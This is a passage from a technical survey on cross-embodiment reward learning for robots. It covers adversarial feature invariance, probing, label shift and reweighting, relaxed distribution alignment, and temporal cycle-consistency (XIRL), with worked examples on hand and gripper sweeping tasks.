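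A probe is a classifier trained afterwards on frozen features. On features trained without an adversary, the probe reached 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information and the adversary had failed to detect the rest. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that predict age, where a simple probe recovered much of what the adversary no longer detected.

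### Why the adversary misses it

The best possible adversary would know how common each feature value is in each domain and always guess the domain where the value is more common. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) notes that if this adversary's accuracy is A, the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is exactly 2A − 1. For the encoder that counts objects in the zone, A is 0.6, so the distance is 0.2. The accuracy of any real classifier gives only a lower limit on the distance. A probe with 56% accuracy means the distance is at least 0.12, but an adversary at 50% does not show that the distributions match, because a better classifier might exist. With a neural-network encoder, nobody can compute how common each feature value is, so engineers train a network to approximate the best adversary, with no guarantee that it comes close.

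A network of limited size can fail to distinguish two very different distributions. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, compared a high-dimensional Gaussian with a finite sample of points from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is as large as possible because the sample consists of isolated points. But if the sample is large relative to the network's number of parameters, no network of that size can reliably tell them apart.

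The adversary can also get stuck in a poor solution, and training the encoder pushes it toward one. Each encoder update uses the adversary's own gradients, so training finds features that defeat this adversary, but a new classifier may still be able to identify the body from them. Elazar and Goldberg found that making the adversary stronger did not reliably help. When they tried to remove information about race, hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units worked no better than the original 300. Five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy only to 54.8%, and with ten, the model could not learn the main task at all.

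Even an accurate measurement of the adversary's accuracy can be ambiguous. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved for a simplified linear case that an encoder that keeps the unwanted information can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it. The encoder that keeps the information can also separate the task's classes by a wider margin, which makes training favor it. For example, if 80% of hand frames and 20% of gripper frames show a finished task, an adversary can identify the body 80% of the time from features that contain only whether the task is finished. A clean encoder would therefore give the adversary 80% accuracy, but so could an encoder that keeps traces of the body.

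### Disguised information

Cetin and Celiktutan called one form of this problem "domain information disguising". If the network that estimates domain information temporarily settles on a poor solution, the encoder can add that information without raising its penalty.

One of their two remedies is the pair of estimators from the previous section. Training uses only the higher estimate, so each penalty contains gradients from only one network. If the encoder learns to fool that network, the other network's estimate can become the higher one and replace it in training, which gives the first network time to recover. Both networks could still miss the same thing.

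The other remedy uses spectral normalization to limit how sharply the expert classifier can respond to its input. This keeps the classifier approximately 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output can change by no more than its input does. Suppose the encoder shifts every gripper feature by 0.01. An unrestricted classifier could amplify that shift into a large change in its output, but a 1-Lipschitz classifier's output can change by at most 0.01. The features still contain information about the body, but that information can have little effect on the reward.

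When body and appearance both changed, removing both remedies lowered the reacher's score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the pendulum's noisier score from 0.92 to 0.75. Removing either remedy alone made almost no difference to the reacher. Task scores are only indirect evidence of how much information about the body remained in the features.

### A proof that some features must reveal the body

A better adversary would not help if the features need information about the body to do their job. Shojaei (2026), in *Task Representations Sufficient for Control Cannot Hide the Robot Body*, a preprint from July, proves a result of this kind. It concerns an outcome y, which is what the robot physically achieves, such as the velocity of its base. The definitions are:

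- Features are ε-sufficient if some decoder can predict the outcome from them with a mean squared error of at most ε.
- Features are δ-invariant if even the best classifier identifies the body from them with an accuracy no more than δ above chance.
- The body-coupling, a, is the accuracy with which the best classifier identifies the body from the outcome alone, with no encoder involved.

Suppose the hand always sweeps at 30 cm per second and the gripper at 10. A classifier that outputs "hand" above 20 cm per second is always right, so a = 1. If the features are good enough to predict the speed, decoding the speed and passing it to this classifier gives a "composed probe" that identifies the body from the features. The best probe is at least as accurate as the composed probe, whatever adversary the encoder trained against.

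The decoded speed will be slightly wrong, and the theorem limits how much accuracy this costs. An error can change the classifier's answer only if the true outcome lies within some distance t of the decision boundary or the error is larger than t. Let b(t) be the share of frames within t of the boundary. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, says that at most ε/t² of the frames have an error larger than t. With equally many frames from each body, this gives, for every t:

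accuracy of the best probe ≥ a − b(t) − ε/t²

The bound is useful only if most outcomes lie much farther from the boundary than the decoder's typical error, which is the theorem's margin condition. In the example, every frame is 10 cm per second from the boundary. If the typical error is 2 cm per second, ε is 4, and the bound guarantees that the probe is right at least 96% of the time. If the typical error is 7 cm per second, the guarantee falls to 51%, barely above chance.

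Shojaei states the theorem for continuous features, but the proof never uses continuity. It depends on how precisely the features predict the outcome, so a coarse code, which replaces the features with one of a few symbols, can avoid the theorem's conclusion. If the symbols are only "moving" and "still", and both bodies move equally often, the code carries no information about the body. In general, coarsening cannot add information about the body, and it removes all of it when both bodies produce each symbol equally often, even if their fine movements differ.

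### Walkers and arms

Shojaei tested the idea on three walkers with four, six and eight legs. Their sensors produce 46, 64 and 82 numbers respectively, so each walker had its own encoder into a shared feature space. Shojaei used two kinds of probe to try to identify the walker. The linear probe compares weighted sums of its inputs. The strong probe, a random forest, combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns.

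From achieved velocity alone, with no encoder, the linear probe identified the body 36.7% of the time and the strong probe 90.3%, where chance is 33.3%. One reason for the gap is that the four-legged walker's forward velocity varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.229 compared with 0.090 for the eight-legged walker. Unusually high and unusually low velocities are therefore both signs of the four-legged walker, a pattern the linear probe cannot capture because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

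Shojaei then trained encoders to predict velocity, with 3, 8 or 16 features and an adversary weight of 0, 1 or 10. The strong probe identified the walker with an accuracy of at least 0.98 in all nine settings. A second experiment used three robot arms, with the velocity of the arm's end as the outcome. From that velocity alone, the linear probe reached 0.335 and the strong probe 0.858. These are some of the results with encoders, where R² is the share of the variation in velocity that the features predict:

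| Bodies | Features | Adversary weight | R² | Adversary's accuracy | Linear probe | Strong probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 3 | 0 | 0.948 | 0.846 | 0.396 | 0.983 |
| Walkers | 3 | 10 | 0.162 | 0.738 | 0.345 | 0.983 |
| Walkers | 8 | 10 | 0.723 | 0.992 | 0.382 | 1.000 |
| Arms | 3 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.917 | 0.360 | 0.920 |
| Arms | 3 | 10 | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.380 | 0.803 |

A researcher using only the linear probe would have concluded that several of these encoders were invariant. The adversary was also unreliable, but it was never fooled on the walkers, where its accuracy stayed at 0.738 or higher. Only in the last row was the adversary's accuracy near chance, and a fresh strong probe was about twice as accurate there. That row is the study's only direct example of a fooled adversary missing body information that was still in the features, and it comes from a single training run.

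Linear probes are still common. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) reports that a linear probe could identify which of 11 robot bodies produced a motion code only 26.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% from the encoder's earlier features and 9.1% by chance. *RecMorph* (2026) reports that probe accuracy drops from 84% to 61% after its network exchanges information between limbs. Both results show that the body became harder to identify with a linear probe, but a stronger probe might still identify it.

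Coarse codes did much better at hiding the body:

| Code | Strong probe (walkers) | R² (walkers) | Strong probe (arms) | R² (arms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| 32 symbols | 0.440 | 0.977 | 0.629 | 0.922 |
| 8 symbols | 0.403 | 0.894 | 0.440 | 0.775 |
| 2 symbols | 0.367 | 0.590 | 0.362 | 0.295 |

With eight symbols, the walkers' code kept 89% of the task signal, and the probe scored only seven points above chance. The first row suggests that these codes divided up something very close to velocity, because the uncoded version predicted velocity perfectly and revealed the body about as well as velocity did. The features in the nine settings revealed more about the body, and if each body occupies its own region of feature space, a code could give each body its own symbols.

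Shojaei also tried a smooth version, which replaces each frame's features with a weighted average of eight shared reference points. The strong probe's accuracy was 0.413 when nearly all the weight went to the closest point, and rose to 0.814 as the weights spread out. A continuous code can therefore still hide the body, provided it comes close to picking a single reference point for each frame.

### Does predicting the outcome cause the leak?

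The nine settings don't show that it does. Shojaei also tested untrained, random encoders, and the strong probe identified the walker every time. Each walker has its own encoder, and separate encoders usually map different bodies to different parts of feature space unless training brings them together. The second row of the first table fits this explanation, because its features predicted only 16% of the variation in velocity but revealed the body just as clearly. Shojaei acknowledges this and relies mainly on the probe that used velocity alone.

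The composed probe supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. In the one setting where Shojaei built it, the classifier identified the walker correctly 90.9% of the time from true velocities and 57.6% from decoded ones, even though the features predicted 94% of the variation in velocity. The differences between the walkers are evidently so small that minor decoding errors hide many of them. A direct probe on the same features reached 99.3%. Features that predict velocity this well must therefore identify the walker with at least about 58% accuracy, and the rest of the direct probe's accuracy may come from the separate encoders.

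The other results have limits too. Shojaei ran most settings with a single random seed and repeated only the walkers' first row with three seeds. In both experiments the outcome depended strongly on the body, so neither shows what happens when that dependence is weak or absent.

For a reward, the most important limit is that the outcome was velocity. A progress reward does not need to predict how fast or how steadily a robot moves. If the outcome is instead the number of objects in the zone, the theorem's floor is how accurately the body can be identified from that number. In the original sweeping data this is 60%, the same accuracy as from the counting encoder's output. If progress were distributed identically for both bodies, the floor would be at chance and the theorem would rule out nothing. Shojaei makes the same exception for coarse outcomes such as "reached the target", which every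 body can achieve in its own way.

Features that reveal the body may also do little harm, since a predictor can ignore that information. Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, trained models that summarize robot motion in a shared code. From every code they tested, a small neural network could tell with 100% accuracy which of two robots had moved. Yet when one robot attempted tasks that only the other had demonstrated, success ranged from 15% to 63% across the models. The two robots had demonstrated different tasks, so the network may have recognized the task instead of the robot. The robot could be identified 77.9% of the time even from the motion of its hand, described in the same terms for both robots.

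### Is the probe reading the body or the room?

With real recordings, a probe can identify the robot without detecting anything about its body. A companion paper, *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* (Shojaei, 2026), probed a released model that controls several kinds of robot from images and instructions. A strong probe identified which of five robots was in use with perfect accuracy at every layer of the network. This result does not by itself show that the model represents the robot's body internally.

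Shojaei then applied the same kind of probe to the raw camera images, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and its accuracy was again 100%, compared with 20% by chance. The five sets of recordings came from different laboratories with different cameras and backgrounds, so a blur of color was enough to tell them apart. The original result therefore does not show how the model represents bodies. The sweeping example has the same problem, because a different camera films each body.

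The companion paper also tested a method that repeatedly removes the directions in feature space that a linear probe can use to identify the robot. Afterwards, a linear probe identified the robot only 7.9% of the time, but a strong probe still did so 71.5% of the time.

Test results also depend on how researchers split the data. Neighboring frames of a video are nearly identical, so if some go into training and others into testing, a model can score well by memorizing the episode. The released model's features predicted 46% of the variation in the robot's actions under such a split, but only 19% when the test used separate episodes.

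### What a sound test would include

A sound test starts after training has ended, with the encoder frozen. The researcher trains several new probes, at least one of them strongly nonlinear, tests them on whole episodes that neither they nor the encoder have seen, and repeats the process with different random seeds. The highest accuracy is the one to report, because every probe gives only a lower limit. A few comparisons then help to interpret it:

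- The same probe on shrunken raw images shows whether the scene alone gives the domain away. If it does, filming both bodies with the same camera in the same room is the only clean way to isolate the body.
- The same probe on an untrained encoder shows how much of the leak comes from the network's design.
- A probe that sees only the true progress shows how much any accurate progress measure would have to reveal.

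A coarse code allows a better check than probing. Jovanović and colleagues count how often each group produces each symbol and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on what any classifier could learn about the group from the code. The same count would work with robot bodies as the groups.

The last of the three comparisons needs some gripper frames with known progress, and those frames also allow a more useful probe. Elazar and Goldberg had a similar problem because race and sentiment were linked in their data, so they trained the probe on a balanced set, where it could not infer race from sentiment. With robots, the researcher would use as many hand frames as gripper frames at each level of progress. Any above-chance accuracy at telling hand from gripper would then come from something other than progress.

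The labelled frames also let us check the predictions directly. Kumar and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on the cases that break the usual pattern. In sweeping, these are the gripper frames where the task is finished and the hand frames where the zone is empty. A predictor that has learned to associate the gripper with unfinished work will do badly on them. This check would also expose the reversed encoder from the first section, whose features would count as invariant even under a perfect probe for the body.

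## What would invariance conditional on progress require?

Comparing hand and gripper frames at the same level of progress tests whether their features match at that level. Training could aim for this match directly instead of matching the overall distributions. But a reward maps a feature value to a level of progress, so it requires the converse, that the same feature value corresponds to the same progress for both hand and gripper.

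### From features back to progress

Bayes' rule connects the two conditions. For a domain D:

P(Y | Z, D) = P(Z | Y, D) × P(Y | D) / P(Z | D)

Invariance conditional on progress requires the distribution of features Z at each level of progress Y, P(Z | Y, D), to be the same for both bodies D. Under label shift, the bodies still differ in how often each level of progress occurs, P(Y | D), so the distribution of progress given the features, P(Y | Z, D), generally differs too.

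Suppose again that the task is finished in 50% of the hand frames and 10% of the gripper frames. The encoder outputs a single on/off feature, which is on in 90% of finished frames and 10% of unfinished frames, whichever body is in view. For every 100 frames from each body:

| | Hand | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, feature on | 45 | 9 |
| Unfinished, feature on | 5 | 9 |
| Share of "on" frames that are finished | 90% | 50% |

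The features have the same distribution given progress, yet "on" means a 90% chance of success for the hand and a 50% chance for the gripper. This discrepancy disappears if the feature identifies completion perfectly, because the task is then finished in every "on" frame for both bodies. It matters most when the image is ambiguous, for example when the gripper blocks part of the zone.

Matching the feature distributions at each level of progress does limit the error. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the error rates on the two bodies then sum to at most twice the balanced error rate, which is the predictor's error rate on the hand at the level of progress where it does worst. In the example, the balanced error rate is 10%, and so is the error rate on each body. The overall error rate on the hand would not give the same guarantee. If 95% of the hand frames showed a finished task,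 a predictor that always output "finished" would be wrong on 5% of them and on 90% of the gripper frames.

### The conflict with marginal matching

Let P₁ be the feature distribution of finished frames and P₀ that of unfinished frames, and suppose both are the same on the two bodies. The overall distributions are then:

- Hand: 0.5 P₁ + 0.5 P₀
- Gripper: 0.1 P₁ + 0.9 P₀

The difference is 0.4 (P₁ − P₀), which is zero only if P₁ = P₀. So under label shift, only features that contain no information about completion can meet both conditions, as *The Pokémon Theorem* proves.

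*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) extends this result to any number of levels, including continuous progress. The extension assumes that the feature distributions of the different levels are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are zero.

An example shows why the assumption is needed. Suppose 25% of the hand frames show an untouched task, 50% a half-finished one and 25% a finished one, while the gripper's shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The encoder gives untouched and finished tasks different values, and gives each half-finished frame one of those two values at random, with equal probability. Each value then occurs in half of the frames on both bodies, and each level of progress has the same feature distribution on both, so both conditions hold. The encoder also separates the start from the finish.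 But the feature distribution for half-finished frames is an equal mixture of the other two, and the reward in the middle of the task is random.

For a success reward, the ideal features encode whether the task is finished and carry no other information about the body. If 50% of hand frames and 10% of gripper frames are finished, and each body contributes equally many frames, the best domain classifier labels finished frames "hand" and unfinished ones "gripper". It is right on 50% of the hand frames and 90% of the gripper frames, or 70% overall.

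Adversarial training pushes the best classifier's accuracy toward 50%, which damages the reward. Each percentage point below 70% adds at least 0.02 to the minimum sum of the two bodies' error rates, up to the 0.4 that exact matching forces. The right target here would be 70%, but the engineer cannot calculate it without knowing how often the gripper finishes the task.

### Weighting the hand frames

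Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep the adversary but reweight the source frames. Each level of progress gets a weight equal to its share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. Finished hand frames get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and unfinished ones get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In a set of 100 hand frames, the 50 finished ones then count as 10 and the 50 unfinished ones as 90, the same proportions as on the gripper. The ideal features now have the same distribution on the weighted hand frames as on the gripper frames, so the best domain classifier performs at chance and the reward is not damaged.

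The weights also fix the on/off feature. The 45 finished "on" frames count as 9 in total, and so do the 5 unfinished ones. A predictor fitted to the weighted frames would give an "on" frame a 50% chance of success, which is correct for the gripper.

Luo and Ren show that both parts of the method are necessary. An encoder cannot change how often each level of progress occurs, so no encoder can give features and progress the same joint distribution on the two bodies. If the features have the same distribution on both bodies at each level of progress, and the weights are correct, any predictor has exactly the same error on the weighted hand frames as on the gripper frames.

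But matching the weighted distributions doesn't guarantee that the features have the same distribution given progress. An encoder could give the gripper's finished frames the features of unfinished ones, and an equal number of its unfinished frames the features of finished ones. The weighted distributions would still match, even though 20% of the gripper frames would be misread. To rule this out, Tachet des Combes and colleagues assume that the feature space divides into separate regions, one for each label, and that both domains use the same region for the same label. Matching alone does not establish this correspondence between the bodies.

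### Estimating the weights without gripper labels

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the weights from a predictor's mistakes. The engineer first tabulates its predictions on labelled hand frames that it was not trained on. This table is called a confusion matrix. For a predictor that uses the on/off feature, it looks like this:

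| Share of hand frames | Truly finished | Truly unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted finished | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Predicted unfinished | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The engineer then runs the predictor on unlabelled gripper frames. It outputs "finished" on 18% of them, which overstates the true share of 10% because it includes false alarms. If the predictor makes mistakes at the same rates on both bodies, the weights satisfy:

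0.45 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.18

0.05 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.82

The solution gives the correct weights, w₁ = 0.2 for finished frames and w₀ = 1.8 for unfinished ones. In matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ, where C is the confusion matrix and μ is the distribution of predictions on the gripper.

The method needs three assumptions:

- At each level of progress, the predictor's inputs have the same distribution on both bodies. Lipton and colleagues require this of the raw inputs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues require it only of the features.
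- Every level that occurs on the gripper also occurs on the hand. Levels that the hand skips by sweeping in all three objects at once have no weights.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. It isn't if the predictor cannot tell two levels apart. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove also gets worse as the matrix approaches that point and as the weights get larger.

When progress is continuous, the engineer must divide it into levels. Finer levels describe the task better, but each has fewer frames, and the predictor confuses neighboring levels more often.

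With limited data, inverting the matrix can greatly amplify sampling errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for the non-negative weights that best fit the equations. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes how to estimate the weights by maximum likelihood instead, treating the predictor's output probabilities as the true ones.

The first assumption, that feature distributions match at each level of progress, is the most problematic because training is supposed to produce that match. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) has the same circularity, since its estimate of the target's label proportions assumes that the features already match given the label.

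Weights estimated from the predictor's outputs can therefore make a wrong alignment look correct. Suppose the encoder is perfect on the hand and reversed on the gripper, so the predictor outputs "finished" on 90% of the gripper frames. The estimated weights are then 1.8 for finished hand frames and 0.2 for unfinished ones. With these weights the feature distributions match exactly, although every gripper prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved more generally that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimate returns those weights, whether or not they are correct.

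The starting weights matter for the same reason. Training begins with every weight at 1, so it starts as ordinary marginal matching. If the features matched completely at that stage, the predictor would output "finished" on half of the gripper frames, and the estimated weights would stay at 1. The method therefore relies on correcting the weights before matching is complete. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights after each pass through the data by averaging the old and new values. In their digit experiments, the estimates moved steadily closer to the true weights but did not reach them.

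Even so, the estimated weights worked well. On the digits with unbalanced source classes, they gained 9.3 percentage points, compared with the gain of about 11 already reported for the true weights. On VisDA, a transfer from synthetic to real images, plain matching reached 52.9% when the source was unbalanced in the same way. Estimated weights raised that to 60.2% and true weights to 62.1%. On 100 other digit tasks with different sets of classes, the weighted method beat plain matching every time. The target data stayed fixed in all of these tests.

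### When the robot's behavior changes

A robot that learns by trial and error produces new target data throughout training. As it improves, the correct weights change:

| Finished gripper frames | Weight for finished hand frames | Weight for unfinished hand frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

An improving robot gets too little reward if the weights are out of date. Suppose the share of its frames that show a finished task rises from 10% to 30%, but the weights stay at 0.2 and 1.8. If the weighted features match and the predictor is perfect on the hand, it outputs "finished" on only 10% of the gripper frames, so at least two-thirds of the frames that show a finished task earn no success reward.

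Updating the weights more often reduces the delay, but each estimate then uses fewer frames. The encoder is also changing, so the confusion matrix needs regular updates too. Averaging old and new weights reduces the noise but lengthens the delay.

### Settling for less than equal distributions

Another option is to let the feature distributions differ somewhat, so that the engineer doesn't need to estimate how often each level of progress occurs. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) requires only that no feature be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. The rule is asymmetric because it places no limit on features that are more common in the source. If 50% of source frames and 10% of target frames are finished, perfect features for unfinished frames are 1.8 times as common in the target, so β must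 be at least 0.8.

One version of the method ranks each batch of source frames by how much they resemble the target and keeps only the most similar ones. With β = 0.8, it keeps 1/1.8 of the batch, or 50 frames out of 90. If the batch has 45 finished and 45 unfinished hand frames and the features are perfect, the method keeps all 45 unfinished frames and 5 finished ones. This matches the gripper's mix of 10% finished and 90% unfinished frames without the method having to estimate either share.

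Wu and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with the same shares, 50% in the source and 10% in the target. With exact matching and no source error, target accuracy could be at most 60%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 59.1%, well below the 89.4% from training on the source alone. With β = 4, all five relaxed versions exceeded 99%. With β = 0.5, which is too small to permit a perfect encoder, three versions averaged between 46% and 79%. The other two still exceeded 97%, presumably because their matching was incomplete.

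The results on real digits were less consistent. When the source, MNIST, had all ten digits and the target, USPS, had only 0 to 4, the sorting version with β = 4 raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Accuracy without adaptation was 74.3%. When the target had only 5 to 9, the same version reached 60.8%, barely above the 59.5% without adaptation.

Johansson and colleagues relax the requirement further by penalizing a feature only where it is more common in the target than in the source and its density in the source is below a chosen threshold. If the hand data include plenty of both finished and unfinished frames, the ratio between them doesn't matter. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, likewise align only the range of features that occur in each domain and find this more robust to label shift than matching full distributions.

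### The information an encoder discards

Johansson and colleagues bound the target error by a sum of three terms. The first is the source error, weighted toward features that are common in the target, and the second is the lack of overlap. The engineer can estimate both. The third, η, is the extra target error caused by information the encoder discarded, and estimating it requires target labels.

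Suppose every hand recording shows the arm pulled back when the task is finished and over the table when it isn't, while the gripper recordings show the opposite. Half of the frames from each body show a finished task. An encoder could keep only whether the arm is pulled back and discard the objects' positions. On the hand, the arm's position is enough to predict completion without error. The feature distributions for the two bodies also match exactly, so the first two terms are zero. But every gripper prediction is wrong, and η is 1.

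An invertible encoder has an η of zero but cannot increase the overlap between the domains. With any other encoder, the engineer cannot check without labels whether the discarded information includes something the gripper needs. Johansson and colleagues suggest training the encoder so that a network can reconstruct the input from the features, which should keep η small.

Their digit experiment suggests that the main problem is sometimes the predictor rather than information the encoder has discarded. As they removed more classes from the target, adversarial matching did steadily worse. Then they froze the encoder and fitted a new predictor to the target's labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features still contained most of the information about the digits, but the original predictor was mapping them to the wrong labels.

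### How much each requirement rules out

For shares of 50% and 10%, counting gives the best and worst gripper error that each requirement permits when the predictor makes no mistakes on the hand:

| Requirement | Lowest gripper error | Highest gripper error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal overall distributions | 40% | 60% |
| Equal distributions after weighting by true shares | 0% | 20% |
| Equal distributions after weighting by estimated shares | 0% | 100% |
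| Density ratio of at most 1.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Overlapping features | 0% | 100% |
| Equal features given progress | 0% | 0% |

Relaxed matching permits the ideal encoder, which exact matching excludes, but it also permits the fully reversed one. Wu and colleagues discuss this risk and prove a guarantee that assumes nearly every target picture is linked to a source picture by a chain of similar pictures, all with the same label. If the encoder's output changes gradually between similar pictures, it cannot then place the two ends of a chain in regions with different labels. In their example, the source has small and medium cats and dogs, and the target has medium and large ones. Pictures of hands and grippers have no such overlap, although recordings of intermediate bodies, such as a person holding a gripper by its handle, might supply part of a chain.

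Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *CASUAL*, try to prevent wrong pairings by aligning the range of features separately for each label. They report better results than earlier methods on several image benchmarks with label shift. Since the target has no labels, they use the predictor's own outputs instead. If the encoder were reversed, those outputs would be reversed too, and the ranges would still line up.

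Knowing the true shares narrows the possible error considerably, and estimating them takes fairly little labeling. A person who labels 100 randomly chosen gripper frames can usually estimate a 10% share to within six percentage points, but has to label new frames as the robot improves.

### What can link the two bodies

The extra information needed to pair states correctly can come from several sources, each with its own assumptions:

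| Link | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Paired frames | Pictures of both bodies at equal progress | The same state is possible on both bodies, and the pairs cover enough of the task |
| Progress labels | A direct check of the scale | The picture shows the progress, and the labels cover the states the robot will reach |
| Preferences | Which of two attempts is better | People judge the result of the task, and some comparisons involve both bodies |
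| Actions | Which movements correspond | Corresponding movements achieve the same thing on both bodies |
| Known dynamics | What each action does to the state | The effects of actions distinguish the right pairing from the wrong ones |

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, studied preferences between videos of different bodies. In their simplest method, a network assigns a reward R to each frame, and the probability that a person prefers video A to video B is:

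P(A preferred) = exp(ΣR over A) / [exp(ΣR over A) + exp(ΣR over B)]

Comparisons within each body would only establish an order for that body. Comparisons between a hand and a gripper connect the two scales, but this formula adds up rewards over whole videos. Suppose a gripper's video is 2.3 times as long as a hand's, both spend the same fraction of their frames at each level of progress, and people like the results equally. The totals must then be equal, so the gripper's average reward per frame is 43% of the hand's. Dividing each total by the video's length would remove this distortion.

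Mattson and colleagues also learn features from people's rankings of three videos. Their reward is based on closeness to a goal, so it requires known examples of finished states. Methods with human feedback often transferred to new bodies even when the demonstrations varied in quality, but they did worse than methods trained only on good demonstrations.

Actions can link two bodies when engineers know the geometry of both. *EasyMimic* (2026) converts hand trajectories into robot actions with inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in a chosen position. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) describes this kind of conversion as brittle when the bodies have different shapes. In sweeping, a gripper that copied the hand's single stroke would probably push one object and leave the others behind.

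A system can also track objects instead of the robot's body. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) models a person's preferences at each step as the predicted motion of points on an object. A robot improved at a task with 10 demonstrations and an hour of practice, and the method clearly outperformed rewards based on distance in time. This approach assumes that the right motion produces the right result, but Wang and colleagues caution that a robot can match the expected motion and still fail at the task.

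*A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) uses a coarse symbolic record of progress as the interface between six simulated arms. For sweeping, the record could be the number of objects in the zone. Each robot would then need to detect that number reliably, which is the same problem as labelling progress.

### Is the condition too strict?

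Equal progress can look different on different robot bodies. A hand might push objects deep into the target zone while a gripper leaves them just inside its edge, and both count as finished. If the features encode how deep the objects are, they will differ between the two robots at the same level of progress, even though they describe both scenes correctly.

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, constructed an example in which enforcing the condition selects the wrong feature. In a robot version, the position of an object in the picture is its true distance past the line plus a shift that depends on the camera:

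| | Hand | Gripper | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shift (cm) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| True position, objects inside (cm) | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| True position, objects outside (cm) | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Position in picture, objects inside (cm) | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Position in picture, objects outside (cm) | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

For the hand and the gripper, the position in the picture has the same distribution given the label, and a threshold of 1.5 cm always gives the right label. With the new camera, that threshold correctly identifies only a quarter of the objects that are inside the zone. If half of all objects are inside, accuracy is 62.5%. The true position would give the right label for all three cameras, and an encoder can calculate it if the picture also reveals the shift. But the true position doesn't have the same distribution given the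 label, because the hand leaves objects deeper in the zone than the gripper does.

The failure appears only with a third camera, so a reward based on the wrong feature would still work with the original two. The condition is not too strict for a single progress score, since the number of objects in the zone satisfies it however deep in the zone they are. But it can be too strict for a long list of features that also describes the scene, and adversarial training usually applies it to such lists.

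Mahajan and colleagues also ran an experiment with two features. One had a simple link to the label that did not hold in the test domain, and the other had a more complicated link that stayed the same. Three marginal matching methods reached 53.0% to 63.1% accuracy in the test domain, and their conditional versions did little better, at 55.9% to 64.7%. Requiring equal features for points known to share the same value of the stable feature raised accuracy to 77.8%.

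For sweeping, the equivalent would be to film the same arrangement of objects with each body in view and require equal features for each pair. The features could then record depth, because both pictures in a pair show the same depth, but someone would have to stage the pairs. Mahajan and colleagues developed a method that searches for the pairs automatically, assuming that inputs with the same label tend to share more of their stable features. On images of digits and clothing, more than half of its ten closest matches agreed with the true ones.

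### States missing from the data

The condition that features be equal given progress applies only to frames in the data. If the gripper has never finished the task, it has no finished frames to compare with the hand's. An encoder can then satisfy the condition at every level the gripper has reached and still give the gripper's first finished frame the same features as a frame showing an empty zone. Weighting doesn't help, because finished hand frames have a weight of zero until the gripper finishes at least once. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore assume that every label occurs in the target when they prove their result for weighted matching.

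The gap also exists within a level of progress. Suppose every recording of the gripper gives a clear view of the objects. During training, the robot might stop with its arm between the camera and an object outside the zone. No recording shows this state, so the condition does not constrain its features. If they resemble those of a finished task, the robot earns the success reward for hiding the object and will learn to do it more often.

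## Does aligning videos in time supply the missing condition?

Every video already contains the order of its frames, so no one has to collect it separately. Zakka and colleagues used this order to train an encoder without progress labels or a record of which body appears in which video. In their method, XIRL, the encoder is trained to match corresponding moments in different videos, whereas marginal matching compares only the overall feature distributions.

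### How the cycle works

XIRL uses an objective from video research called temporal cycle-consistency. Take one video of a hand and one of a gripper, and let u_k and v_k be the features of their k-th frames. For frame t of the hand's video, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the frame's soft nearest neighbor in the gripper's video. This is a weighted average of all the gripper's features, ṽ = Σ a_k v_k, where the weight a_k is proportional to exp(−‖u_t − v_k‖²), so the closest frames count most.
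2. Return to the hand's video. Frame k gets a probability b_k proportional to exp(−‖ṽ − u_k‖²).
3. Compute the average frame number of the return, μ = Σ b_k k.
4. The loss is (μ − t)², which is zero if the cycle ends where it began.

Training averages this loss over frames and pairs of videos, including pairs that show the same body. The trained encoder then supplies the reward from the first section, the negative squared distance to the average final frame.

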